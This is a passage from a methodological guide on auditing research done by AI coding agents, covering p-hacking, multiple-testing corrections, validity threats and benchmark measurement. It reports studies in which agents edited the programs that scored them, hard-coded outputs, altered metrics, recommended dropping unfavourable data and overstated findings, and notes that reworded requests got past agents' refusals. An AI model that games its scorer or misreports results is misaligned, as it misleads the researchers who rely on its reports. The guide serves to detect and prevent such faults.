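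A language model read every transcript and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented output or the wrong estimate. It rejected 23% of runs under neutral instructions and 57% under instructions that encouraged p-hacking. But the conclusions also shifted with the instructions among the runs it approved. So an auditor who finds one analysis sound can't rule out that whoever wrote the prompt steered the result.

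In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the immigration study with 20 runs each of Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5). Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. In all three groups, most 95% intervals included zero.

In a separate condition, the researchers told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mainly because it left out the decision rule for how many significant estimates would count as support. Under neutral instructions, about 19% of Claude Code's estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, so a typical run already contained around ten results that an agent could quote in support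 of the hypothesis.

A prompt that gave the agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Both studies suggest that an opinion in the prompt matters much less than an instruction to find support. Liu's results fit this pattern less well, because an encouraging remark about earlier research nearly doubled how often Opus claimed success.

The two studies differ on where the bias enters. Bertran and colleagues traced the spread of results to choices such as control variables and regression methods, while Alizadeh and colleagues found the bias in the step from estimates to a verdict. The studies used different models, datasets and prompts, so it is not yet clear which pattern is more common. An auditor should examine both the list of analyses and the rule used to draw a conclusion from them.

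### Whether agents p-hack without instructions

Researchers disagree about whether agents p-hack without being asked. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), covers 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results.

Other researchers draw different lessons from this study. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that a reworded request gets past the refusals. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites it and the study by Luo and colleagues as evidence that AI scientists p-hack "frequently and without human direction".

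That last claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The refusals count against it. Luo and colleagues did find biased selection by test score, but they found no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look better.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the wording of the prompts. Agents refused to manufacture statistical significance when the prompt explicitly asked for it. But when Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", agents often reported effects that did not exist. The agents in InnovationEval had a score to beat, though nobody told them to pick out good runs. So an agent's refusal to p-hack on request is weak evidence that it doesn't p-hack in its own analyses.

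### Favourable weeks in A/B tests

Daley and colleagues found the same problem in everyday use at Meta. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Meta's agent helps employees retrieve and diagnose those results. In several sessions, it recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some employees also asked for such techniques, and occasionally succeeded. One asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?"

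A 28-day test contains four separate weeks and 22 overlapping seven-day periods. If the new version has no effect, the chance that a single metric is significant at the 5% level in at least one period is between 19% (as for four independent tests) and 68% (as for 22). Extending a test after seeing its results also raises the false-positive rate. An experimenter who checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will find a false effect about 14% of the time.

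Fixed code computes every figure in the tables and charts of the agent's reports, so an auditor who traced the figures to their source would find nothing wrong. Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, after-the-fact exclusions, and tests that employees extended after seeing results. Employees may look anywhere when debugging, but a decision to launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the test began.

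### Counting and correcting

The auditor should count every run in the log as an attempt, including the failed and discarded ones. The count should also include every analysis within a run, because one script can fit a thousand regressions, and every time the agent scored something on the test set. If a person started ten agents and kept the best paper, the auditor should also count the other nine agents' attempts, even though they won't appear in the winning agent's log.

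With a full list of *m* p-values, the auditor can apply Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below a chosen level, usually 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ *m*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before it count as significant.

Suppose an agent ran five tests and got p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. The first three thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The first two results pass and the third fails, so two of the four results below 0.05 remain significant.

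The correction works even when the tests are related. Suppose *h* of the *m* hypotheses are true nulls, meaning there is no effect. The first true null that the procedure rejects must have a p-value at or below 0.05 ÷ *h*, because at most *m* − *h* hypotheses can have been rejected before it. Each true null has at most a 0.05 ÷ *h* chance of a p-value that low, so the chance that any of the *h* has one is at most *h* × 0.05 ÷ *h*, or 5%.

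If the record is incomplete, the auditor can calculate how many tests the agent could have run with the result still significant after correction. A p-value of 0.0004 remains significant after correction for up to 125 tests, since 0.05 ÷ 125 = 0.0004. Kucharski's p-value of 0.019 remains significant after correction for at most two.

For searches that pick the highest score, the simplest remedy is to select the winner, leave it unchanged, and score it once on seeds and questions that the search didn't use. The new score has no upward bias from selection, however many candidates the agent tried, so the auditor doesn't need a complete count. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which the agent measures how much scores vary between seeds before it credits any improvement. The agent then reruns its best result on new seeds and accepts it only if it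 beats the baseline by at least twice that variation.

Checks that use less compute remove less of the error. The system in *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a new best program at once if it improves the score by more than two standard deviations of the noise. For a smaller improvement, a second run with a new seed must also beat the old score. This prevents much of what the paper calls "champion pollution", in which lucky programs displace better ones. But if the old score is accurate, a program that is only as good as the old one still has about a 26% chance of acceptance: a 2% chance of one very lucky run plus a 24% chance of two mildly lucky ones. A rule that accepted any improvement in score would accept it half the time.

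Some agents already measure the noise unprompted. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to speed up a model's training, and gave them an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs tended to rank near the top. Measuring the noise may have helped, or stronger models may be more likely to measure it.

### A plan fixed in advance

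Preregistering a study limits the main claim to the few analyses in the plan. The agent may still run others, as long as it labels them exploratory.

An agent can weaken this protection by running a complete analysis in minutes and writing the plan afterwards. The agent therefore has to file the plan before it can see the outcome data, and the safest way to guarantee this is for the launching software to withhold the data until then.

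The auditor should also compare the plan with the log. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 specifications per run, but it ran 2.6 times that number. The human teams also exceeded their plans, running 1.8 times as many specifications as they had planned. Extra analyses do no harm if the plan states which results would count as support and the agent follows that rule.

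### Reporting the whole spread

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of analytic choices and reports all the results. In the honesty example, the agent might have two ways of marking partly correct answers, three rules for handling refusals, and a choice of whether to weight all question types equally. These make 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 analyses. If the agent reports that the gap ranges from one to six points across the 12, readers can see how much the five-point gap depends on these choices.

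This used to be laborious, but Jessica (2026) points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that a researcher can now ask Claude Code to replicate a paper's analysis and add any variations they want. Bertran and colleagues propose that AI-generated analyses should routinely include such a report and the prompts.

The 12 analyses all use the same ten trained copies, so they are not independent, and their agreement can't be converted directly into a p-value. The auditor can instead test all 12 together. There are 252 ways to divide ten copies into two groups of five. For each division, the auditor repeats the 12 analyses and records the largest gap in favour of A. If the real division gives a larger gap than any of the other 251, the p-value is 1 ÷ 252, or about 0.004, which already accounts for the agent having tried 12 analyses.

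Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. An agent could fill the list with variations that favour its claim, so a long list offers little protection by itself. dyb, in *editorial screening when science is cheap*, summarises an economics paper which estimates that coding agents make specification search about 170 times cheaper. On that paper's model, journals would have to demand roughly 7,000 robustness checks per paper, up from about 50, to keep false discoveries at the conventional level. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but a handful of extra checks chosen by the agent clearly offers little protection. The auditor should draw up the list, preferably before seeing the results.

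Prompts belong on that list when a language model supplies the data. Kosch and Feger (2025) warn in *Prompt-Hacking* that researchers can keep adjusting a prompt until the output supports their hypothesis. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh apply multiverse analysis to this problem. They set out 2,592 combinations of model, persona, wording and other settings for language models that stand in for survey respondents.

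### Preregistering for the next language model

Ordinary preregistration works poorly when a language model does the measuring, because the researcher can try any number of prompts on the model before preregistering one. Thomas and colleagues propose that the researcher choose the prompts, settings and analysis using current models, then preregister them with a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards.

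The researchers tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, a model estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the true figure was presumably zero. In the other, it judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. They used 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it moved the answer at least three percentage points in the desired direction.

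The hack failed on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. The failure rate was still at least 60% when a dishonest researcher chose strategically which combination to preregister, and it was at least 50% when all the models came from one provider. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model to appear. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%.

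About a quarter of the hacks carried over, so a result that survives may still be a hack. A bias that successive models share would survive every time. The researcher also has to wait for the next model's release, and employees of an AI company may have access to it before the public does.

The method protects only against choices that exploit the quirks of a particular model. If an agent drops the unfavourable days from an A/B test, a new model running the same analysis will get the same result, though fresh data would expose the choice. The method is more useful when a language model marks the answers, as it might in the honesty example. The auditor could then have a newer model mark them again, using the agent's original marking instructions, and see whether the five-point gap remains.

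## Internal validity: whether the named method caused the result

A gap can be far too large for chance and still have nothing to do with the method that the agent credits. Method B's shortened training in the honesty example could produce such a gap. To judge internal validity, the auditor looks for everything else that differed between the arms of the experiment (the groups that received different methods):

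observed gap = effect of the method + effect of every other difference + chance

More seeds and corrections for multiple tests address only differences due to chance. The two arms' results can also differ because of anything the agent did to one arm and not the other. An auditor with a full record can compare the arms' scripts, settings and dates line by line. The threats that Campbell and Stanley listed for classroom research are a good guide for this comparison.

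### Classroom threats in an agent's experiment

Selection means that the groups differed before the treatment began. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) examines whether rounds of criticism from a second model help AI-written software tests catch more planted bugs. In its first experiment, each arm started from its own newly generated tests. For one software package, five of these starting sets caught 29, 32, 35, 36 and 45 of 69 bugs before any criticism. An arm could therefore have led by ten bugs simply because it started with better tests. In the second experiment, the researchers saved each starting set and continued it under all three conditions, so every arm began with the same tests.

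The arms of a comparison can also differ in their data. Luo and colleagues examined systems that could test a method on a subset of a dataset or on synthetic data, then report the result next to a reference score for the full dataset.

History is an outside event that affects one arm of an experiment and not the other. Agents' experiments are exposed to it because they often use hosted models, which the provider can change at any time. During the work behind *WATERFALL* (2026), a provider's change made a hosted model reject the study's images as too large.

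In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), coding agents worked over 584 runs to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The agents did better with a larger language model than with a smaller one, but the runs with the larger model took place a day later, so a change at the provider could also have caused the gain. The researchers found no drift between the first and second halves of the later batch, and an earlier set of 17 runs, in which the two models overlapped in time, showed a gain of similar size. These checks make a change at the provider an unlikely explanation but don't exclude it. Alternating between the two models from the start would have avoided the problem.

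Instrumentation covers changes and faults in the measurement. Before the main study in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents tested the apparatus for 65.5 hours. The test exposed more than a dozen success signals that referred to the wrong thing, such as a simulation's normal exit after a fatal input error. The researchers then adopted a rule of judging success only by what a run had produced. A fault like this biases a comparison if it occurs more often in one arm.

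Attrition means some runs drop out. Suppose the agent in the honesty example had started eight copies with method A, but three had collapsed during training. The five remaining copies average 71%. If the other three would have scored 50%, the average for all eight would be 63%, which is below method B's 66%.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four coding agents 12 hours to improve the best published models on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. When an agent saved no usable model, the researchers reran the attempt. Gemini needed a second run on four benchmarks, a third on two and a fifth on one. On the benchmark that took five runs, which involves cleaning up signals in a search for dark matter, Gemini made the largest gain of the four agents. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the reruns probably inflate Gemini's average. *InnoGym* (2025) has a similar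 weakness. It reports the best of three runs and counts only runs with a valid submission, so an agent that fails twice can look as good as one that never fails.

The remedy is to decide in advance which runs to exclude. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting how many runs dropped out, giving the result with and without them, and never excluding a run because of its score. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) gives a good account of its runs. It reports that a stage stopped and had to be restarted in 91 runs, in 59 of them because of an interruption such as a usage limit or a crash, and that the researchers moved discarded outputs from 35 runs to folders that no agent could read.

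Regression to the mean is the tendency of things chosen for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. A school that sends its worst readers to a special class will usually see them improve, because some of them had a bad day at the first test. An agent mistakes this effect for the result of a change when it follows up only its luckiest run and blames the next change for the drop, or when it revises its instructions after a bad run and credits the revision for the recovery. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents improve from their own experience, includes a control in which nothing changes between passes. One frozen agent scored 35%, 32.5%, 27.5% and 45%. If it had rewritten its instructions after the third pass, the rewrite would have seemed to add 17.5 points.

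The size of this effect depends on the noise. Zhong and colleagues repeated six of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts three times each. In analysing images of Mars, the original gain was 46% and the repeats gave 44% to 48%. In modelling electricity grids, the original gain was 64% but the repeats gave 65%, 33% and 29%, because the agent found the best reformulation of the problem in only two of the four attempts.

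### Agents that change their own scorer

Sometimes the agent itself changes the measurement. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks in a workspace where they could edit any file, including the program that computed their score. Without being told to, they changed the scoring in about half of the episodes, which often raised the reported score above the one from an untouched copy of the program. The study recorded no attempts to use held-out data. Moving the scoring out of the agents' reach eliminated the inflated scores but made the median run take 25–31% longer.

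The rate of one half is a poor guide to current agents, because the language models were small and old (TinyLlama and an early Qwen). It may also reflect the setup more than agents in general. Two versions of the agent contributed equal numbers of episodes, so one version that always edited the scorer and another that never did would give the same figure. The more durable result comes from scripted attacks, in which protecting only the scorer or only the held-out data left the other exposed, so an agent's workspace needs both protections.

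Zhong and colleagues found that agents severely gamed the evaluation in five of 12 pilot tasks, including by using favourable subsets, altering metrics and hard-coding outputs. For the main experiment, they gave the agents only training and validation data and had a separate agent score the results on a hidden test set. Auditing agents that had caught every known case from the pilot flagged no misconduct in any of the new runs. However, the researchers had also repaired the tasks, some of which originally lacked clear metrics or complete scripts, so the improvement may not be due to the hidden test alone.

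The behaviour is not universal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs and code of agents that spent six days on unpublished research questions, and found no significant misrepresentation of experiments or data. Expert reviewers judged the agents' work, so the agents had no single score to inflate.

### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage happens when information from the held-out test set reaches the training process or the choice of model. The test score then partly reflects information that was already used to build the model. The simplest case is a training file that contains test examples with their answers. An agent can also cause leakage by using the whole dataset to choose input variables before splitting it, or by using information from after the forecast date.

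Leakage seldom helps both arms equally, because a method that memorises more of its training data gains more when that data contains the answers. If it does help them equally, the gap between them may remain.

The flight experiment shows how a few runs that break the rules can distort a ranking. Each agent had a training file, a labelled evaluation file for checking its progress, and no access to the final test. Each run was scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In 312 runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found five in which the agent had added the evaluation file to the training data, and five in which the predictions for one flight depended on the other flights in the batch. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. The best run overall scored 0.829, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules.

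This was not leakage in the strict sense, because no agent saw the final test. The evaluation flights came from the same year as the test flights, so a model trained on them may actually have predicted better. It would be a mistake to credit the agent's improved code for a gain that came from extra data. Auditors can catch the batch fault without reading any code by checking whether a flight's prediction changes when the other flights in its batch change.

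The environment can leak answers too. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used left some way for an agent to find reference solutions. The developers closed the leak they found in the test files before running their own evaluations. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists used auditing agents to prevent test data leaks and detect forbidden downloads.

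A shortcut is a pattern in the dataset that predicts the answer for a reason unrelated to the claim. Every file in the flight experiment had one. The instructions described the departure time as the scheduled time, but it was the actual departure time, which nobody would know when making a forecast. All the agents had this field, so it doesn't explain why one beat another, but it does undermine any claim about how well their models forecast delays. The auditor can test a suspected shortcut by removing the field, retraining both arms and seeing how much of the result remains.

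### A baseline with less tuning

Researchers usually try several settings of a method, such as different learning rates, and keep the best. Suppose an agent tries five settings of the baseline and 100 of its own method, and all of them are equally good. By the best-of-*n* calculation from the previous section, the best score will exceed the true score by about 1.16 standard errors on average for the baseline and about 2.51 for the new method. The new method will therefore appear to lead by about 1.35 standard errors on average. If the agent trains one copy per setting and scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of two points, this lead is 2.7 points. Trying 20 settings of the baseline would cut it to 1.3 points, and trying 100 would remove it.

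A fresh test removes all of this advantage only if the advantage is all luck. Suppose some settings really are better than others, and their true scores also have a standard deviation of two points, around the same average for both methods. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so the new method's expected lead grows to 1.35 × 2.8 = 3.8 points. Half of that is luck and disappears when the agent rescores each method's best setting on new seeds and questions. The other 1.9 points are real and will reappear on every later test, but they come from the longer search. The agent can show this only by searching the baseline's settings just as thoroughly.

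*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a baseline an experimental control and argues that it should get at least as much care and computing as the new method. It adds that many apparent improvements shrink or vanish when the baseline gets this treatment. Agents may need an explicit instruction to give it. Zhong and colleagues wrote instruction files to make agents more ambitious, and one of them forbids agents to spend the first round tuning the baseline. That rule makes sense when the goal is a better model, but it would bias a claim about why the new model is better.

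Zhong and colleagues did run a useful control for tuning. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same hardware and the same 12 hours but let it change only the published model's settings, not its structure or training objective.

| Task | Average gain, all changes allowed | Gain from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying astronomical events | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Predicting DNA activity | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Cleaning up dark-matter signals | 7.5% | 3.5% |
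| Predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Analysing images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Modelling electricity grids | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning could account for nearly half of the gain in the second and third tasks, but only about a tenth in the last three. An agent that credited a new idea for its whole gain would overstate the idea's effect much more on the DNA task than on the electricity grid task.

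A finding can fail once the baseline gets the same training budget as the new method. In one of the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues followed, an agent's paper compared ways of steering a language model's persona. After a poor automated review, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the paper's main claim no longer held. In the other project, an automated reviewer objected that the agent had used its own reimplementations of earlier methods as baselines instead of the released code. A careless reimplementation makes a baseline perform worse than it should, as does too little tuning.

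### Checks and what each one rules out

| Check | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Extra tuning, training or attempts in one arm | A poor implementation of the baseline |
| Removing one component at a time | Credit for a part that adds nothing | Parts that work only in combination |
| Placebo treatment | Effects that any similar treatment would have | Faults that also affect the placebo |
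| Shuffled labels | Test answers reaching the training process | Shortcuts and duplicated examples |
| A scorer the agent cannot change | Altered scoring | Leakage, or a badly chosen measure |
| Independent rebuild | Coding errors and undisclosed differences between arms | Faults in data or tests that both versions share |

A budget should cover everything that could raise the score, including the number of attempts. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) tests a method in which several agents explore at once and the best one continues. Its comparisons include the best result from four independent runs that share the same total budget. Without that comparison, readers could not tell whether the method helped or four attempts were simply better than one. Equal limits are not always enough. *RSI-Opt* (2026) warns that its equal caps do not equalise the computing actually used, so the auditor should compare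 the amounts in the logs.

Removing one component at a time, which researchers call ablation, shows which parts of a method matter. *EPOCH* (2026) describes a research agent with four main components and tests it on six tasks with each component removed in turn. Without its memory, the agent's win rate in the game 2048 rose from 7% to 15%, and its accuracy on a language task rose from 47.7% to 49.8%. The complete system did better than the version without memory on the other four tasks. The two increases may be noise, but they give little reason to credit the memory for the agent's success on every task. Ablation can underrate a component when another one does the same job, because removing only one of them has little effect.

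A placebo looks like the treatment but lacks the part that is supposed to work. If method A adds a round of training on dialogues about honesty, the placebo is an equally long round on dialogues about something else. If the placebo also adds five points, the gain came from the extra training rather than from the honesty content. Placebos can also test the auditor's own instruments. Atinafu and Cohen ran 960 episodes with an agent that did nothing, and their detectors never flagged it for tampering.

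The auditor can check for leakage by randomly shuffling the labels across the whole dataset and repeating everything the agent did, including the choice of variables. Without leakage, the procedure should score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task. A score well above that means the test labels are reaching the training process. The check cannot find a shortcut like the departure time, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

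A similar test for an agent that interprets data is to remove the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) withdrew the data that supported the correct answers to a set of biology questions. Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They stated that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of these runs, and in 84% of those they gave the expected answer anyway. The agents presumably relied on what they already knew, so a high score on the original questions was weak evidence that they had analysed the data.

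An independent rebuild is the check that takes the most work, but it requires the fewest guesses about what went wrong. The person or agent doing it should train both arms from scratch, because reusing the original baseline would preserve any handicap it had.

### Correct results with wrong explanations

Even a clean comparison shows only that the treatment as a whole raised the score. Agents' papers usually also explain why, and that explanation needs its own evidence.

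Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. In four of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight by two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent reached a result supported by the data it presented, but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted.

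Three of the Claude agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of photons arriving in roughly the first quarter of each event. At a distance of 10 metres, that share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. But when Eulig counted the photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first one, the share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

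The agents' measure depended on the number of photons. An electron event produced about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. These lengthened the event, so most of its light fell within the first quarter of its duration. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only a few photons, the difference disappeared.

An agent can use its data to reject one false claim and then make another that the same data refute. Eulig gave five agents a partly false hint about the physics, and all five checked the false part and rejected it. One of them then defended its choice of measure with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

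To catch such mistakes, Eulig proposes using the explanation to predict the result in a setting the agent did not use to support it. Suppose the agent in the honesty example says that method A works by stopping the model from going along with a user's mistaken suggestion. The gap should be larger on questions that include such a suggestion than on plain ones. If it isn't, a person should review the explanation before anyone relies on it.

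This check flagged four of the seven faulty explanations. Catching the other three, which concerned the initial burst, required a measure already known to be sound, and an auditor of a new discovery might not have one. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so the fact that they caught all seven doesn't show how many they would catch in new work. Passing the check doesn't prove an explanation, since a wrong one can make a correct prediction. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and Eulig classified every attempt alone.

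### When a better score needs no explanation

Someone who only wants a good model might object that if a model does better on data the agent never saw, they can use it without knowing what caused the gain. Eulig accepts this when the data in use resemble the test data, as they might for a classifier that keeps doing the same job.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's results support the objection when the goal is to choose a program, but not when it is to rank the agents that wrote it. Keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts raised the median AUC by 0.008 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.010), and a user gets that benefit whatever caused it. But when they compared two agents running on the same language model, using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28–44% of the time.

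So the objection holds for a claim about one finished model, tested on untouched data and used under the same conditions. Unequal tuning doesn't undermine that claim, because the user also benefits from the tuning. Leakage and altered scoring still matter, because they make the score a poor predictor of the performance the user will get. The objection fails when the agent credits its method for the gain, because other researchers will apply that method to different models without the extra tuning or data that may have produced the gain.

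Conditions may soon change even for a single finished model. On flights from the year after the test, the programs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment kept only a third of their improvement over the original.

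## Construct validity: whether the measure matches the claim

Suppose the agent in the honesty example retrains method B for the full number of steps and the five-point gap remains. The auditor can now say that method A raised the score on the 500-question test. But the agent claimed that method A makes models more honest, and to accept that claim the auditor needs evidence that the score measures honesty.

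### From a concept to a score

Nobody can observe honesty, reasoning or safety directly, so researchers have to measure something observable in its place. This step, called operationalization, involves deciding what the concept means, which tasks bring it out, how to mark each response, and how to combine the marks. The agent in the example took honesty to mean giving correct answers, and its questions, answer key and percentage score all followed from that.

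*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) instead defines a model as dishonest if it says something it does not believe. The test elicits the model's belief in a neutral way, then gives the model a reason to lie and compares the two answers. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty did not. The agent's test would therefore tend to rank larger models as more honest, even if they lie just as readily under pressure.

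The agent's test has both faults Messick described, since it leaves out lying under pressure and also measures factual knowledge. The second fault can be hard to spot from a benchmark's name. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is "not answerable". A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

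A poor operationalization can also hide a real effect. In the light-detector experiment, Eulig had five agents follow a fixed five-step procedure, and all five had the idea of measuring the share of light that arrives early. Four counted light over windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, although the two particles differ most at 0.5 to 2 nanoseconds. These four found only a weak difference and dropped the measure. Five other agents received the exact formula, and all five used it successfully. So when an agent reports that an idea failed, the auditor should check whether the agent measured it in a way that could have worked.

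### Convergent and discriminant evidence

The auditor can't compare the agent's test of honesty with a perfect measure, because none exists. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed checking instead whether a test relates to other measures as one would expect from the concept.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Academic ambition could explain that correlation just as well as anxiety could. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a much less likely explanation.

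High correlations with other measures of the same concept are convergent evidence, and low correlations with measures of different concepts are discriminant evidence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test needs both. They also wanted researchers to measure each trait by at least two methods, since two tests can agree just because they share a method.

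One of their examples used data from 1934 on schoolchildren who rated one another and took a word-association test. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure agrees with itself.

| | Honesty, peer rating | Courtesy, peer rating | Honesty, word test | Courtesy, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, peer rating | (0.80) | | | |
| Courtesy, peer rating | 0.74 | (0.82) | | |
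| Honesty, word test | 0.12 | 0.06 | (0.38) | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 | (0.28) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Two measures of the same trait should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that differ in both trait and method.
3. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in a similar pattern whichever method is used.

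The two honesty measures correlate only 0.12. Peer-rated honesty correlates slightly more with courtesy on the word test (0.14) and far more with peer-rated courtesy (0.74), so honesty fails the first three requirements. The fourth requirement needs at least three traits. The children were probably rating how much they liked each other. The word test's low reliability explains some of the weak agreement, but not most of it. With reliabilities of 0.80 for the peer ratings and 0.38 for the word test, two measures of exactly the same trait would have an expected correlation of √(0.80 × 0.38), or about 0.55.

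Desai and colleagues applied similar checks to AI by scoring 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the rest ranked the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models similarly, but so did those with different labels. The researchers could not tell "knowledge" benchmarks from "reasoning" benchmarks by their results. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and for refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were near or below zero. An agent that reports a "safer" model on one such benchmark might have found the opposite on another with the same label.

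The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

The researchers also found the problem of shared methods. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-text answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. When the researchers grouped benchmarks by whether they used such a judge, being in the same group predicted similar rankings, but sharing a concept did not. When they divided the benchmarks into three formats instead, a shared concept did predict similar rankings, but only about half as strongly as a shared format.

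### How agents weaken the link

An agent that searches for a higher score can make a test stop measuring the concept it was meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of ability, but if both improve, the test may still measure ability.

Suppose the agent tries 150 variants of method A and keeps the one with the best honesty score. That variant may be better only at answering short factual questions. New questions of the same kind would rule out luck, but such a variant would do well on them too, so the auditor needs a different kind of test. For the same reason, a benchmark that ranks ordinary models correctly may not work for models that an agent has selected for their scores on it.

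Agents also change the measure. Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced the accuracy scores in its instructions with others. Lee and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* reports that 120 of 135 submissions had unmet method or protocol requirements. Many of these failures may not have involved measurement, but they are common enough that the auditor should compare the metric and dataset in the original task with those in the code.

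Finally, an agent can give its result a broader name than the measurement supports. For example, "skill in data analysis" would be too broad a name for the biology scores in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy on the questions, but 41% on a stricter score that depends on whether their answers change when the evidence does. When the researchers hid the gene names, the agents responded more to reversed evidence. They could apparently analyse the data but often let prior knowledge override it.

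### How much evidence a claim needs

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework that starts from the claim instead of the benchmark. It distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on a particular exam), from a construct, which is abstract (such as reasoning). The further the claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts.

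| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions accurately | The questions cover the subject, and the result holds for other question sets |
| The model would do well in a PhD qualifying exam | All of the above, and GPQA scores predict exam scores |
| The model is good at scientific reasoning | All of the above where a suitable exam exists, and GPQA agrees with other reasoning tests and separates reasoning from memorized knowledge |

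Salaudeen and colleagues looked only at the evidence in the original GPQA paper. They found good support for the expertise behind the questions, but no test of whether the scores predict later performance and no comparison with other measures of reasoning.

The framework uses five kinds of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. Content validity (whether the test covers the subject) and criterion validity (whether it predicts an outside standard) mostly fall under construct validity in the four-part scheme. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the score, which Messick also considered.

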